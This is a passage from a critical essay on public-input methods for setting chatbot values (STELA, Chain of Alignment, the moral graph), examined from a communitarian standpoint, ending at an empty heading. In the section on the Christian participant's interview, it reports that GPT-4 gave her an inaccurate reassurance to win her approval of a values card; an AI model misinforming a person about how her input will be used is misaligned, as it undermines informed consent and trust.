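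Before the session, participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale of appropriateness and wrote their reasons. A professional moderator then asked them to explain their ratings and respond to each other, and made sure they took turns. After discussing each conversation, participants rated it again privately. In each group's first session, the moderator also asked what was missing from the samples, and the researchers used their suggestions to prepare the second session.

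### How talk became rules

Two of the researchers took notes and separately turned participants' criticisms and suggestions into provisional rules. For example, a comment that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. The two then compared their lists and kept even the rules that only one of them had found.

The participants did not vote on the rules, and Bergman and colleagues describe no minimum level of support. One person's remark could therefore become a rule, whereas a proposal on Polis needed wide agreement. This keeps concerns that a vote would remove, but a rule in the list shows only that someone in the group said something like it, and the rest of the group may have disagreed.

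Merging the rules sometimes changed them. The women's group had a rule against making "too many assumptions" about the user, and two other groups had similar rules about assuming a user's preferences. The researchers combined the three into a rule against assuming anything about the user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user states it. The merged rule is stricter than the women's version, which allowed some assumptions, and broader than the other two.

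Four experts checked that the rules were clear and faithful to the participants' comments, but the participants did not check the rules. A second review compared the rules with legal and human rights standards. The researchers left its suggestions out of the final list because that review was not meant to follow the participants' views.

### Comparison with developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with 57 for Anthropic's Claude, 23 for DeepMind's Sparrow and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all of them into ten categories, and a rule could belong to more than one. These are the percentages for six of the categories:

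| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Humble | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Factual | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Harmless | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Rights-respecting | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |

Impartiality shows the largest difference in favour of the STELA rules. Participants objected when a chatbot favoured one group or treated one culture as the norm. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people who are often disbelieved or ignored may be especially sensitive to this. They may be right, but the general public in Anthropic's experiment also emphasised impartiality more than Anthropic did, so a history of marginalisation may not be needed to explain the difference.

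The groups also had a different idea of helpfulness from the one in Sparrow's rules, which mostly call for relevant and concise answers. The STELA rules call for context and sources. For example, when a chatbot attributed the underrepresentation of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers, a participant called this partly correct but pointed out that states do not provide the same services to Black schools.

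Developers wrote far more rules about avoiding harm. According to *Desired behaviors*, a paper on the ethics of machine learning, researchers at Anthropic chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria in 2021 partly because they were simple and memorable, and other companies adopted them with small changes. The STELA participants also had no rules about human rights or existential risk, but this is weak evidence about their priorities because they were discussing samples about offensive speech. The categories also exaggerate the difference between the participants' rules and the developers'. The researchers who sorted the rules give freedom from discrimination as an example of a right, yet they filed a STELA rule against prejudice towards racial and religious groups under impartiality.

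Some rules came from only one group. Latina/o/x participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour. A national vote could easily miss rules like these. But the experts' list of themes already included describing Latina/o/x people as "illegals", so the researchers may have prompted the rule about "illegal aliens".

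### What discussion changed

Participants rated every sample before and after discussing it, so the researchers could have measured whether discussion changed their minds. The paper's main text does not report whether it did. The comments it quotes are individual reactions to a chatbot's answer, and none shows one participant persuading another.

The sessions produced reasons, which votes on Polis could not. In the scholarship example, a participant worried that a hasty answer about money could discourage someone from applying to university at all. That concern explains the purpose of a rule against unqualified advice and would help an annotator apply it. But people can also give reasons in an interview or a written survey, and the STELA participants had written some before they met. The study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so it cannot show what the discussion added.

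Bergman and colleagues accept that the process was not fully deliberative, because nobody asked the participants to reach a consensus. It was not fully participatory either, because the participants did not propose the rules themselves. For a communitarian, the missing consensus matters more, because having to agree on an answer would have made each group work out what its members owe one another. Instead, the groups could stop once everyone had commented.

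### A shared label and a shared way of life

Bergman and colleagues take their idea of community from sociology, where the word covers relationships based on demographic, cultural, political and other links that give people a strong sense of collective identity. But they recruited participants by demographic label, which groups people who share a characteristic, whether or not they have ever met. Only a community with shared practices can have a tradition in MacIntyre's sense. Its members do things together, such as worship, farm or run a school, and have institutions that teach newcomers and correct mistakes.

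The STELA groups were of the first kind. "Southeast Asian" could include a Vietnamese Catholic, an Indonesian Muslim and a Thai Buddhist, who share no language, religion or authority. The researchers acknowledge that their groups are large and varied. African Americans do have institutions of the second kind, such as churches and historically Black universities, but the study did not recruit through them. In the sessions, participants identified themselves by two letters. This protected their privacy, but it suited people speaking for themselves better than people answering to a community they would return to.

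Group membership still predicts some judgements. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), researchers asked people inside and outside various groups to rate how toxic online content about those groups was. Outsiders rated content aimed at Asians as less toxic than Asians did, but rated content aimed at Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. People who face the same treatment evidently learn things that outsiders get wrong. This supports the claim that people form their values and judgements in communities. It doesn't show that the members hold any good in common, and the researchers could measure the difference by collecting individual ratings.

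### Chain of Alignment: public objectives, expert rules

In STELA, experts prepared the themes and checked the rules. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, gave experts a larger role. They argue that a person choosing between two chatbot answers relies on both her values and her predictions of what each answer would lead to. She may want a user in a health crisis to survive, but choose the worse answer because she knows little about medicine. Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public what a chatbot should achieve, and asked experts which rules would achieve it.

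They tested this on three kinds of mental health conversation, from general information to emergencies. About 300 Americans took part in an online dialogue, where they considered the subject, wrote statements and voted on other people's. The researchers scored each statement by its max-min agreement:

$$\alpha_s = \min_d a_{d,s}$$

Here *a* is the estimated share of demographic segment *d* that agrees with statement *s*, so the score is the share who agree in the segment where agreement is lowest. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, turned the statements that scored above about 50% into draft objectives. Seven mental health experts improved the drafts in a video workshop, and another 300 or so members of the public voted on the results. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment.

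Unlike the Polis score, this method can protect a small community, because a single segment can block an objective by opposing it. But this works only if the researchers list the community as a segment and enough of its members take part. Muslims made up 1% of the sample, or about three people in a vote of 300. Protestants made up 31% of the sample but 46% of the population.

Between 96% and 98% of voters supported the final sets of objectives, with a margin of error of two points. An earlier process, in which people voted on a policy for the chatbot's behaviour, had reached 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher because the new process separated values from predictions, and people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. Few people would oppose objectives such as the user understanding the issue better and avoiding impulsive actions. As with Anthropic's public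 constitution, some of the agreement probably comes from leaving the hard choices for later.

The experts then helped produce 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation. They judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective, and a rule's weight *w* was the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. A language model graded how well an answer followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the answer's total score was the weighted average of these grades *g*:

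$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, g_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

If an answer fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

To test the scores, mental health experts judged how well 65 chatbot answers served the objectives. The scores correlated closely with their judgements (0.841), and almost as closely when every rule had equal weight (0.833). The scores also separated the answers that the experts thought served the objectives from the others very well (an AUC of 0.964, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). This is good evidence that written rules can reproduce expert judgement in this field. But no member of the public judged the 65 answers, and the study did not measure whether any user was better off.

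### Do the experts have a tradition's authority?

Mental health care is a practice in MacIntyre's sense, and the experts earned their standing within it. But the public did not belong to that practice, and the design gave the experts the final say only over means. The experts could edit the objectives, but the public had to ratify them.

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre criticises this division of labour. He describes the modern therapist as taking people's ends as given and being concerned only with technique. An authority in a religious tradition, by contrast, can tell members that they have misunderstood what they should aim for. Konya and colleagues expect that more capable AI systems could eventually replace their experts, and found that GPT-4 already judged the effects of rules about as well as a single expert, though not as well as several together. Replacing experts with AI makes sense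 if their role is to predict outcomes, but much less sense if they are judges whose authority comes from belonging to a community and answering to it.

Ends and means are also hard to separate. One rule bars the chatbot from giving unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as leaving a partner, and the experts rated it as a good way to prevent impulsive actions. In a community that expects elders to give such advice, the rule expresses a view about who may advise whom. Experts who treat it as a prediction about what prevents impulsive actions could introduce their profession's values without a vote.

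### Later studies of discussion

Large consultations still often involve no discussion between participants. When OpenAI collected follow-up data for its survey, it let people write their own criteria for a good answer but did not show those criteria to anyone else. Other companies have paid for discussion. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a forum of 503 people in India and the United States, though they were again a representative sample rather than an existing community.

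Better evidence on how to run a discussion comes from two university classes that wrote their own rules for using generative AI in coursework. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PolicyCraft*, randomly split each class in two. Both halves could propose, edit and discuss rules online, but one half could also vote on concrete cases and link them to the rules. In the first class, 14 of the 19 rules from the half with cases won majority support, compared with 7 of 31 from the other half. In the second class, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19. Students who used the cases also found it easier to understand why people disagreed.

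The groups were small, and the half with cases also had AI drafting assistants. In the second class, the two halves produced almost the same number of popular rules, so the main gain there was fewer unpopular ones. Still, the result supports STELA's decision to start from specific conversations. A class is also closer to a community with shared practices than a STELA group was, because it has a common purpose and a teacher with recognised authority. In this case, the teacher turned the best-supported rules into official policy. *Botender* (2025) applied a similar method to existing communities on Discord, an online chat platform, and found that members could use generated scenarios to design bots around their own norms.

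In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people need to be present in a discussion. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants changed their allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined a discussion themselves, and by 13.9 when an AI agent interviewed them and spoke on their behalf. They were also more satisfied when they took part directly. The difference in opinion change is small, and a larger change is not necessarily better. More importantly, everyone else in the discussion was an AI agent, so the study could not show what people learn from one another.

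AI agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier trial by Anthis and colleagues, agents representing simulated people drafted policies in ordinary language and agreed at the first opportunity in every discussion. The researchers switched to budgets because those forced the agents to choose between priorities. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar problem, using 500 recorded human discussions of a logic puzzle. Unlike most questions about a community's values, the puzzle has a correct answer, so the finding may not carry over directly. But a developer who replaced a community's members with simulated ones would risk losing the disagreements the discussion was supposed to bring out.

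## The moral graph: values gathered by interview and ranked by wisdom

Researchers can also learn people's reasons by interviewing them one at a time. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what should guide ChatGPT in a hard conversation. Participants then compared the collected values, and their judgments formed a moral graph, a network in which an arrow between two values shows which one participants judged wiser in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues call the method Moral Graph Elicitation.

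The three work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, though Lowe did most of his work on the project while at OpenAI, which funded the trial. *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, an early report on the project, describes the goal as a single model that Republicans, Democrats and people of different cultures could all consider wise. The designers hoped this would keep differently tuned models from proliferating. They therefore looked for values that a whole public could accept, rather than trying to give any one community its own model.

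### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues take their first definition from Taylor: values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because the person cherishes intimacy for its own sake, while the opening hours matter only as a means to having dinner.

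To make this definition usable, they look at what people pay attention to when they choose. They call each thing a person attends to an attentional policy. It is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well. A value, in their final definition, is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card records one such set, with a title and a short summary. Here is a card from the trial, slightly reworded:

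> **Igniting Curiosity**
>
> ChatGPT should try to make the user curious, and help the user do the same for other people. It should attend to:
>
> - moments when the user's eyes light up with interest
> - signs that the user's curiosity is real
> - chances to guide the user towards a passion

Cards can separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all come under "honesty". One is about doubting your own claims, another is about how a listener might misunderstand you, and a third is about whether your words feel true to yourself.

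However, a list of things to notice doesn't specify what to do about them. The curiosity card came from a scenario in which a parent asks how to get a child to do his homework. An assistant following the card would look for signs of interest, but the card doesn't cover whether to recommend taking away the child's computer. It also fits a human adviser better than a chatbot, which can't see anyone's eyes light up in a text conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ in some contexts, such as therapy.

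### The interview

Each participant chose one of three scenarios, each a message that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent says that their 10-year-old spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework, and asks how to make him behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

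GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. People usually answer such questions with goals, rules or slogans, so the researchers gave GPT-4 several follow-up questions. It could ask what the participant attends to when making similar choices, or what good a rule is meant to protect. If that didn't work, it could ask for a personal story or about someone the participant admires. Once it had a list of attentional policies, it checked that the participant valued them for more than instrumental reasons and turned them into a card, which the participant could ask it to change.

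Different people often describe the same value, so the system also merged duplicate cards. Before showing participants a new card, it searched a common pool for cards with similar attentional policies, and a language model checked whether any of them expressed the same value. One of the strict criteria for a match was that someone following either card would have to pay attention to exactly the same things. If the system found a match, it showed the participant the existing card and asked how well it represented them. Otherwise, the new card joined the pool.

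When asked afterwards, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well. This is a good result, but some of them were approving a card that GPT-4 had written for someone else, apparently without seeing their own beside it. They could easily have agreed with a well-written card without noticing what it left out.

### Judging which value is wiser

As Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser", a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This might be because A clarifies what was really important about B or balances B with other things that matter. A language model draws the context from the scenario as a short phrase, such as "When advising someone in distress".

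The definition does not depend on any supreme moral principle, because each value only has to improve on the one before it. Of the methods discussed so far, this one comes closest to how a tradition corrects itself, because the better value has to account for what was right about the worse one.

Comparing two cards in this way is difficult, so GPT-4 wrote stories to help. A prompt first grouped cards that could plausibly be better or worse versions of each other. For a pair of cards, GPT-4 worked out what both were really about, what a person would learn by moving from the first to the second, and how the attentional policies would change. It then wrote a story about a fictional person who makes that move.

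One story goes from a card called "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator had wanted to instil discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth, and now understands that curiosity can be a stronger motive for both. Each participant read three such stories, chosen for their similarity to the participant's own value, and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the system drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context.

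Participants did not rank some values against each other. For example, they considered neither fostering a healthy family environment nor igniting curiosity wiser than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues call moving between these two values a shift in focus, because the person has decided that a different good matters without learning anything new about the old one.

### From arrows to a leading value

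A developer training a model needs to know which value should guide it in each context. Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading value with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. In the moral graph, arrows take the place of links.

Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A in the same context. If one verdict were enough for an arrow, the graph would run from B to A to D. Counting direct votes gives A and D one each, so they tie. PageRank separates them. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, each value passes 85% of its score along its outgoing arrows, and the remaining 15% of the total is shared equally. D has no outgoing arrow, so assume that its weight is spread evenly over all three values. The scores, which add up to 1, are then:

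$$B = 0.05 + 0.85\,\frac{D}{3}$$

$$A = 0.05 + 0.85\left(B + \frac{D}{3}\right)$$

$$D = 0.05 + 0.85\left(A + \frac{D}{3}\right)$$

Solving these gives about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. D scores highest because it improved on A, which had improved on B.

PageRank can even rank a value above one with more direct votes. If a fourth value, C, is added with an arrow pointing to A, then A has two incoming arrows and D has only one, but on the same assumptions D still leads by 0.41 to 0.34. The people who compared A with D decide the result here, even though others thought highly of A.

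Very few people could have decided each arrow in the trial. If 500 participants each judged three stories, they gave at most 1,500 verdicts, which produced 100 arrows. That is an average of at most 15 verdicts per arrow, and fewer if some stories failed to win a majority. A majority of eight people could therefore decide which value leads in a context. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report a minimum number of verdicts for an arrow.

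Their use of PageRank also assumes that wisdom is transitive, meaning that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. They acknowledge this assumption and think their trial supports it for one step, but say it needs more research.

### Results of the trial

The sample represented the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and their work produced 85 separate values, 100 arrows and one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they started. These are the main results for participants:

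| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

Klingefjord and colleagues also had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was. Participants whose messages were rated more ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

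The 89% for fairness comes from showing participants their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and asking whether its position was fair. But in an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% as the share of people who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, since people can accept that they lost a fair vote without thinking that the winners were right. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the figure as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. The question supports only the weakest reading, that participants thought their value's position was fair, and it does little to show that wisdom is transitive.

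Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the values were useful beyond the scenario they came from. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. The researchers conclude that the values generalise.

They may well do so, but the system had picked the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, so cards from other scenarios already had an advantage. The result also fits poorly with another of the method's aims, giving specific guidance. If a card about abortion suits a question about rioters' weapons just as well, it can't contain much that is particular to abortion. The contexts attached to the arrows have to supply that detail.

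The trial also tested whether the method finds expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. In the abortion scenario, the researchers counted having had or considered an abortion as relevant experience, and found 60 conversations involving that experience. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of them (22%). As the researchers added more participants' arrows, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

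This is the effect we would expect from the small example above, and it is a real advantage over a simple vote. However, Klingefjord and colleagues show it for only one of the 20 values these conversations produced, so their claim that expert values "often" rise to the top goes further than the evidence. The women also disagreed. One Christian participant, who had once thought she was pregnant and said she would have had an abortion, ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", which did not win.

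All of this evidence is from the United States. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

### The case against averaging values

Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging people's values or picking the most popular ones for two reasons. Much disagreement comes from people's different circumstances, such as living alone or in a family of twelve, and an average discards what each person knows about which values suit their circumstances. People also learn as they meet new situations and notice what they had overlooked. Averaging finds "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge" because it gives no extra weight to values that reflect this learning.

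In a hypothetical group of 100 parents, 80 put strictness first. The other 20 once did too, but they found that their children only worked when someone was watching, and they now try to interest the children in the work itself. A vote would choose strictness. In the moral graph, the 80 would read about a parent who made the same change as the 20, and they could decide that this parent had become wiser even though they had not made the change themselves.

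But if most of the 80 were unconvinced, no arrow would appear, even if the 20 were right. The method can recognize a value as wiser only if a short story can convince most participants that it is. MacIntyre would expect this to be a serious limit, because the child in his example, who plays chess for sweets, can't judge the game's other goods before learning to play properly. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants could assess moral reasoning they hadn't lived through. The participants largely agreed with each other, but this doesn't establish that they were right.

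### Are publicly voted principles too vague?

The researchers mainly object that Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI is meant to identify values but instead identifies agreement on "arbitrary comments", such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Some of these comments seem to be policies and others goals, and two people who vote for the same one may have different values in mind. They argue that statements that appeal to opposing groups are especially likely to be vague, citing the public principle that favours the response with the most good qualities. Edelman and colleagues make the same criticism and add that such principles are impossible to apply meaningfully across different contexts.

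The complaint is largely justified, as several of the public's 75 principles are almost empty. But the example about rectifying historical injustices appears to be one of the contentious seed statements that did not make it into the public's constitution.

Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the difference with a conversation about a boy who doesn't want to take Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders. GPT-4 searched the moral graph for values that fitted each stage of the conversation and used them to write its replies. For comparison, they had Claude 2.1 pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each stage. One principle it picked was to favour responses that support "life, liberty, and personal security", which offers little help to a worried parent.

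The values cards look more useful here, but the conversation is only an illustration, because one of the researchers played the parent and the two sides used different language models. It also used Claude's own constitution, although the caption attributes the principles to the collective version.

### Two comparison studies on Polis

To compare the two methods, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies on Polis, each with 300 Americans recruited to be representative in the same way as their interview participants. One study repeated Anthropic's exercise of picking rules for a chatbot. They say it used the first 25 of Anthropic's seed statements, but Huang and colleagues report only 21. The other study asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion, and started with 25 of the first messages participants had sent in the interviews.

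Klingefjord and colleagues then asked people in all three groups about the process, including whether they trusted it and whether their contributions expressed what they cared about. The moral graph scored higher than Polis on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

This is useful evidence because the second Polis study dealt with the same hard question as the interviews, so a harder subject can't explain its lower scores. But the methods differed in several ways. In the interviews, participants talked one-on-one with a chatbot and received a polished statement of their values, which could make them feel represented whatever happened to those values afterwards. On Polis, they voted on other people's raw opinions about abortion, some of which they probably found offensive. If another group had taken part in the interviews and then voted on the cards in the ordinary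 way, the results would have shown how much the arrows and PageRank contributed.

The questions were also about the process and the graph. Nobody judged a model trained on the results, and Klingefjord and colleagues agree that a full test of legitimacy would need to include what people think of the model's behaviour.

### Does the method avoid aggregation?

Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not want "an aggregative social choice mechanism". They compare their method with Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. On both sites, a large group works on a shared structure and eventually approves of it.

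Even so, the moral graph aggregates individual judgements twice. A majority vote decides each arrow, and PageRank combines the arrows into a ranking.

The method therefore has some of the familiar problems of voting. Suppose three participants rank three values, from wisest to least wise, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three consider A wiser than B, two consider B wiser than C, and two consider C wiser than A. Each participant is consistent, but the arrows form a cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles where a question is fundamentally about power, and suggest handling those cases with separate models or another method, such as voting. But majority voting can also produce a cycle without any struggle for power, as it does in this example. They found only one cycle and ignored its arrows, but a graph with 100 arrows among 85 values has little room for cycles.

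The method nevertheless combines a different kind of input than RLHF or Polis does. A participant judges how two values relate, and can decide that a stranger's value improves on her own. That judgement can be mistaken, and someone could give her a reason to change it. Adding up such judgements is more like asking several people whether a proof works than asking them which dessert they want. The method still aggregates, but it doesn't average the strength of people's wishes.

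The comparison with Wikipedia is less convincing, because Wikipedia's editors can read and answer each other's arguments and undo each other's changes. The trial's participants never met. They could edit their own cards, but they couldn't rewrite a story or reply to people who disagreed with them.

Klingefjord and colleagues also compare PageRank to filling a job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals. Respected people have more influence in such a chain because the people whom many others recommend make the next recommendations. Values cards can't make recommendations, so the next arrow depends on whichever participants happened to read that story, and participants gain no standing from having judged well before. PageRank weights verdicts by their position in the graph, rather than giving some people more weight for what they have learned,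 as a tradition does.

### GPT-4's part in the result

The participants supplied the values and the verdicts, but language models conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, identified duplicates and chose which pairs to compare. With 85 values there are 3,570 possible pairs, even before counting the different contexts, so 1,500 verdicts could not have covered half of them. Participants could reject the connections that GPT-4 proposed but could not propose others.

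The stories are the most worrying part. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the prompts so that each change would seem a plausible gain in wisdom. The story about discipline and curiosity argues only for curiosity. The researchers compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote, but in a good deliberation people hear reasons on both sides.

The opposite story would be easy to write. A father could start by following his son's interests, watch him give up each one when it became difficult, and realise that curiosity doesn't last without discipline. If most readers agreed that this father had also become wiser, their judgments would mainly reflect the writing. Researchers could test this by showing each version to half of the participants, but Klingefjord and colleagues report no such test. The scarcity of cycles doesn't rule out the problem, because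 if GPT-4 consistently writes stories in one direction, participants will seldom see one that goes the other way.

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that model bias can affect the method, and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. That would help, especially since real stories would include changes that a language model might not think of. But people usually tell such stories from the point of view they ended up with, so the stories would probably still favour the later value.

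### Has anyone trained a model on a moral graph?

Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train a model on their graph, though they did not try either. A developer could generate several answers to a message, look up the leading value for the message's context, and have people or a language model rate how well each answer follows that value. Or the developer could generate an answer for each value that applies in that context and train a reward model to prefer answers based on wiser values. Either way, the leading value could change during a conversation, for example if a user who started by asking for advice began to panic.

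The plan to train a model goes back to the start of the project. In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute promised in *OpenAI x DFT* to later gather values globally and fine-tune a language model on them. Klingefjord then promised an open-source model, a dataset and an academic paper within about four to six months in the funding proposal *Wise AI*. The final report on that grant says only that the money came from other sources and refers readers to a newsletter. By the 2024 paper, the group was fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and expected to know soon whether users liked it.

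The institute released a model in 2024, but trained it on synthetic data rather than the participants' graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* describes a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each of a set of harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory questions, a language model identified what would be worth attending to and wrote an answer based on it. The institute then trained the smaller model on this data using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. This fits the institute's *Research Applications*, which lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as the basis for its open-source model.

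WiseLLama-8B uses the values card format, but its values did not come from interviews or votes. It also labels parts of its answers with the values that supposedly inspired them. The institute presents these labels as a view into the model's decisions, but the model generates them along with the rest of the text, so they don't prove that a value had any influence. The 78 crowd workers who assessed the model for the institute found its answers more interesting and novel, but the institute did not consider the findings conclusive. There is no accompanying paper.

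Apparently no one has yet published a test of a model trained on a moral graph that people built. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues described the wider family of methods that includes the moral graph as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They also listed as an open question whether Moral Graph Elicitation can capture collective values in larger and more diverse populations.

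## What the moral graph interview does with a religious conviction

Nobody has published a test of a model trained on participants' values, so the interviews are the best evidence of what the method does to a belief. Klingefjord and colleagues print one in full, between GPT-4 and a Christian woman who chose the abortion scenario. They treat it as a success because she began with something like a slogan and ended with a values card. But she was telling ChatGPT what God forbids, not trying to describe herself.

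### From a commandment to a card

The woman was asked how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl considering an abortion. She replied that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul and feels pain, and that an abortion would be murder. A language model rated this the most ideological of the first replies to the scenario.

GPT-4 answered that she seemed to value life as sacred, and asked for a personal story about a decision based on such values. She instead argued that God said "Thou shalt not kill", that people in ancient times already had ways to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the law. Someone who knew the texts could have discussed this biblical interpretation with her. Readers have long argued, for example, over a passage in Exodus about men who injure a pregnant woman in a fight. GPT-4 thanked her, remarked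 that her faith strongly influenced her decisions, and asked again for a story.

This time she told one, about thinking she was pregnant as a student. She would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself then. She was already a Christian, but she had since matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. GPT-4 suggested that she valued the process of maturing and reflecting, and asked what stood out about it. She said how scared she had been, and that she now thought of how others would feel, but that this would help only if she remembered to look to the Bible, which she said tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. GPT-4 asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said it did.

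GPT-4 then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. An assistant following it would attend to situations where those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of loyalty and blessing (which she had not mentioned), actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. The card doesn't mention God, the Bible or the unborn child.

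She approved of the card as long as the user was a Christian. She explained that her Bible teaches that other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to her personal values and would not guide its conversations with everyone. She refused again, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. GPT-4 then asked whether the card was right for its conversations with her, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value and left the card unchanged.

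GPT-4's reassurance was wrong, because a card in the graph could affect what ChatGPT tells anyone. According to *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, the designers wanted one model for people of every ideology and culture. GPT-4 probably improvised the reassurance, but the woman gave her approval only after receiving it. The graph could have recorded her condition, since every arrow has a context and "when advising a Christian" could have been one. However, a language model writes the contexts from the scenario, and participants have no say in them.

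### Why the researchers count this as robustness

Her card ended up in the graph's branch on religion, where the leading value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues consider the card less ideological than her first reply, and the leading value less ideological still. They count this progress as evidence of robustness, meaning that outsiders can't easily use slogans or campaigns to change which values guide the model.

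Whether they are right depends on what counts as ideology. They define an ideological statement as a statement meant to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. But the prompt for rating the first replies had a broader test, which covered political slogans, strong normative judgments about other people's lives, and attempts to persuade the reader.

The woman's reply didn't mention laws or parties. It presumably scored as highly ideological because it judged and tried to persuade, but the girl in the scenario had asked what she should do, and it is hard to answer that seriously without judging or trying to persuade. An abolitionist who told a slaveholder that slavery was a sin would probably have scored highly too. On this test, a conviction counts as less ideological just by demanding less of other people.

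### The communitarian reading

The woman made a claim about what is true, based it on scripture and addressed it to everyone. The card turns this into her personal wish to live by her religion. An atheist could approve the card without any view on whether abortion is killing.

She talked about what "our Bible" teaches and what "we" should do when we are unsure, but GPT-4 switched to "your faith" and "your values" in its replies. Sandel makes a similar complaint about treating religious duties as attachments that people choose. She reads the Bible with confidence because she thinks it is true, but GPT-4 mainly recorded that she was confident.

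The moral graph interview's design encourages participants to explain a rule by the good it is meant to protect. When a participant offers a rule, GPT-4 can ask what that good is. This works well for a rule like "never interrupt", which protects people's chance to be heard. But a believer may keep a commandment because God gave it, and regard obedience itself as the good.

In a table comparing rules with the values behind them, Klingefjord and colleagues also list the rule of following the religious leader's word. The corresponding values, which came from real participants, are about helping the user find people with more wisdom and life experience and see their life as someone older would. These are sensible things for an assistant to do, but the translation loses the idea that a tradition has its own judges, such as a priest or an imam, whose office or years of study give them an authority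 that a kind, experienced aunt doesn't have.

Communitarians should be careful about claiming the woman as an ally, though. *morality by what standard*, from the Colson Center, a Christian organisation, places God's standard above all traditions, values, laws and majority opinions. If the card had recorded that her church forbids abortion, it would have kept more of what she said, but she would probably still have objected that it reported her belief without considering whether it was true. On MacIntyre's account, the members of a tradition argue about what is true, and an observer who only lists their conclusions misses the argument.

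### The defence

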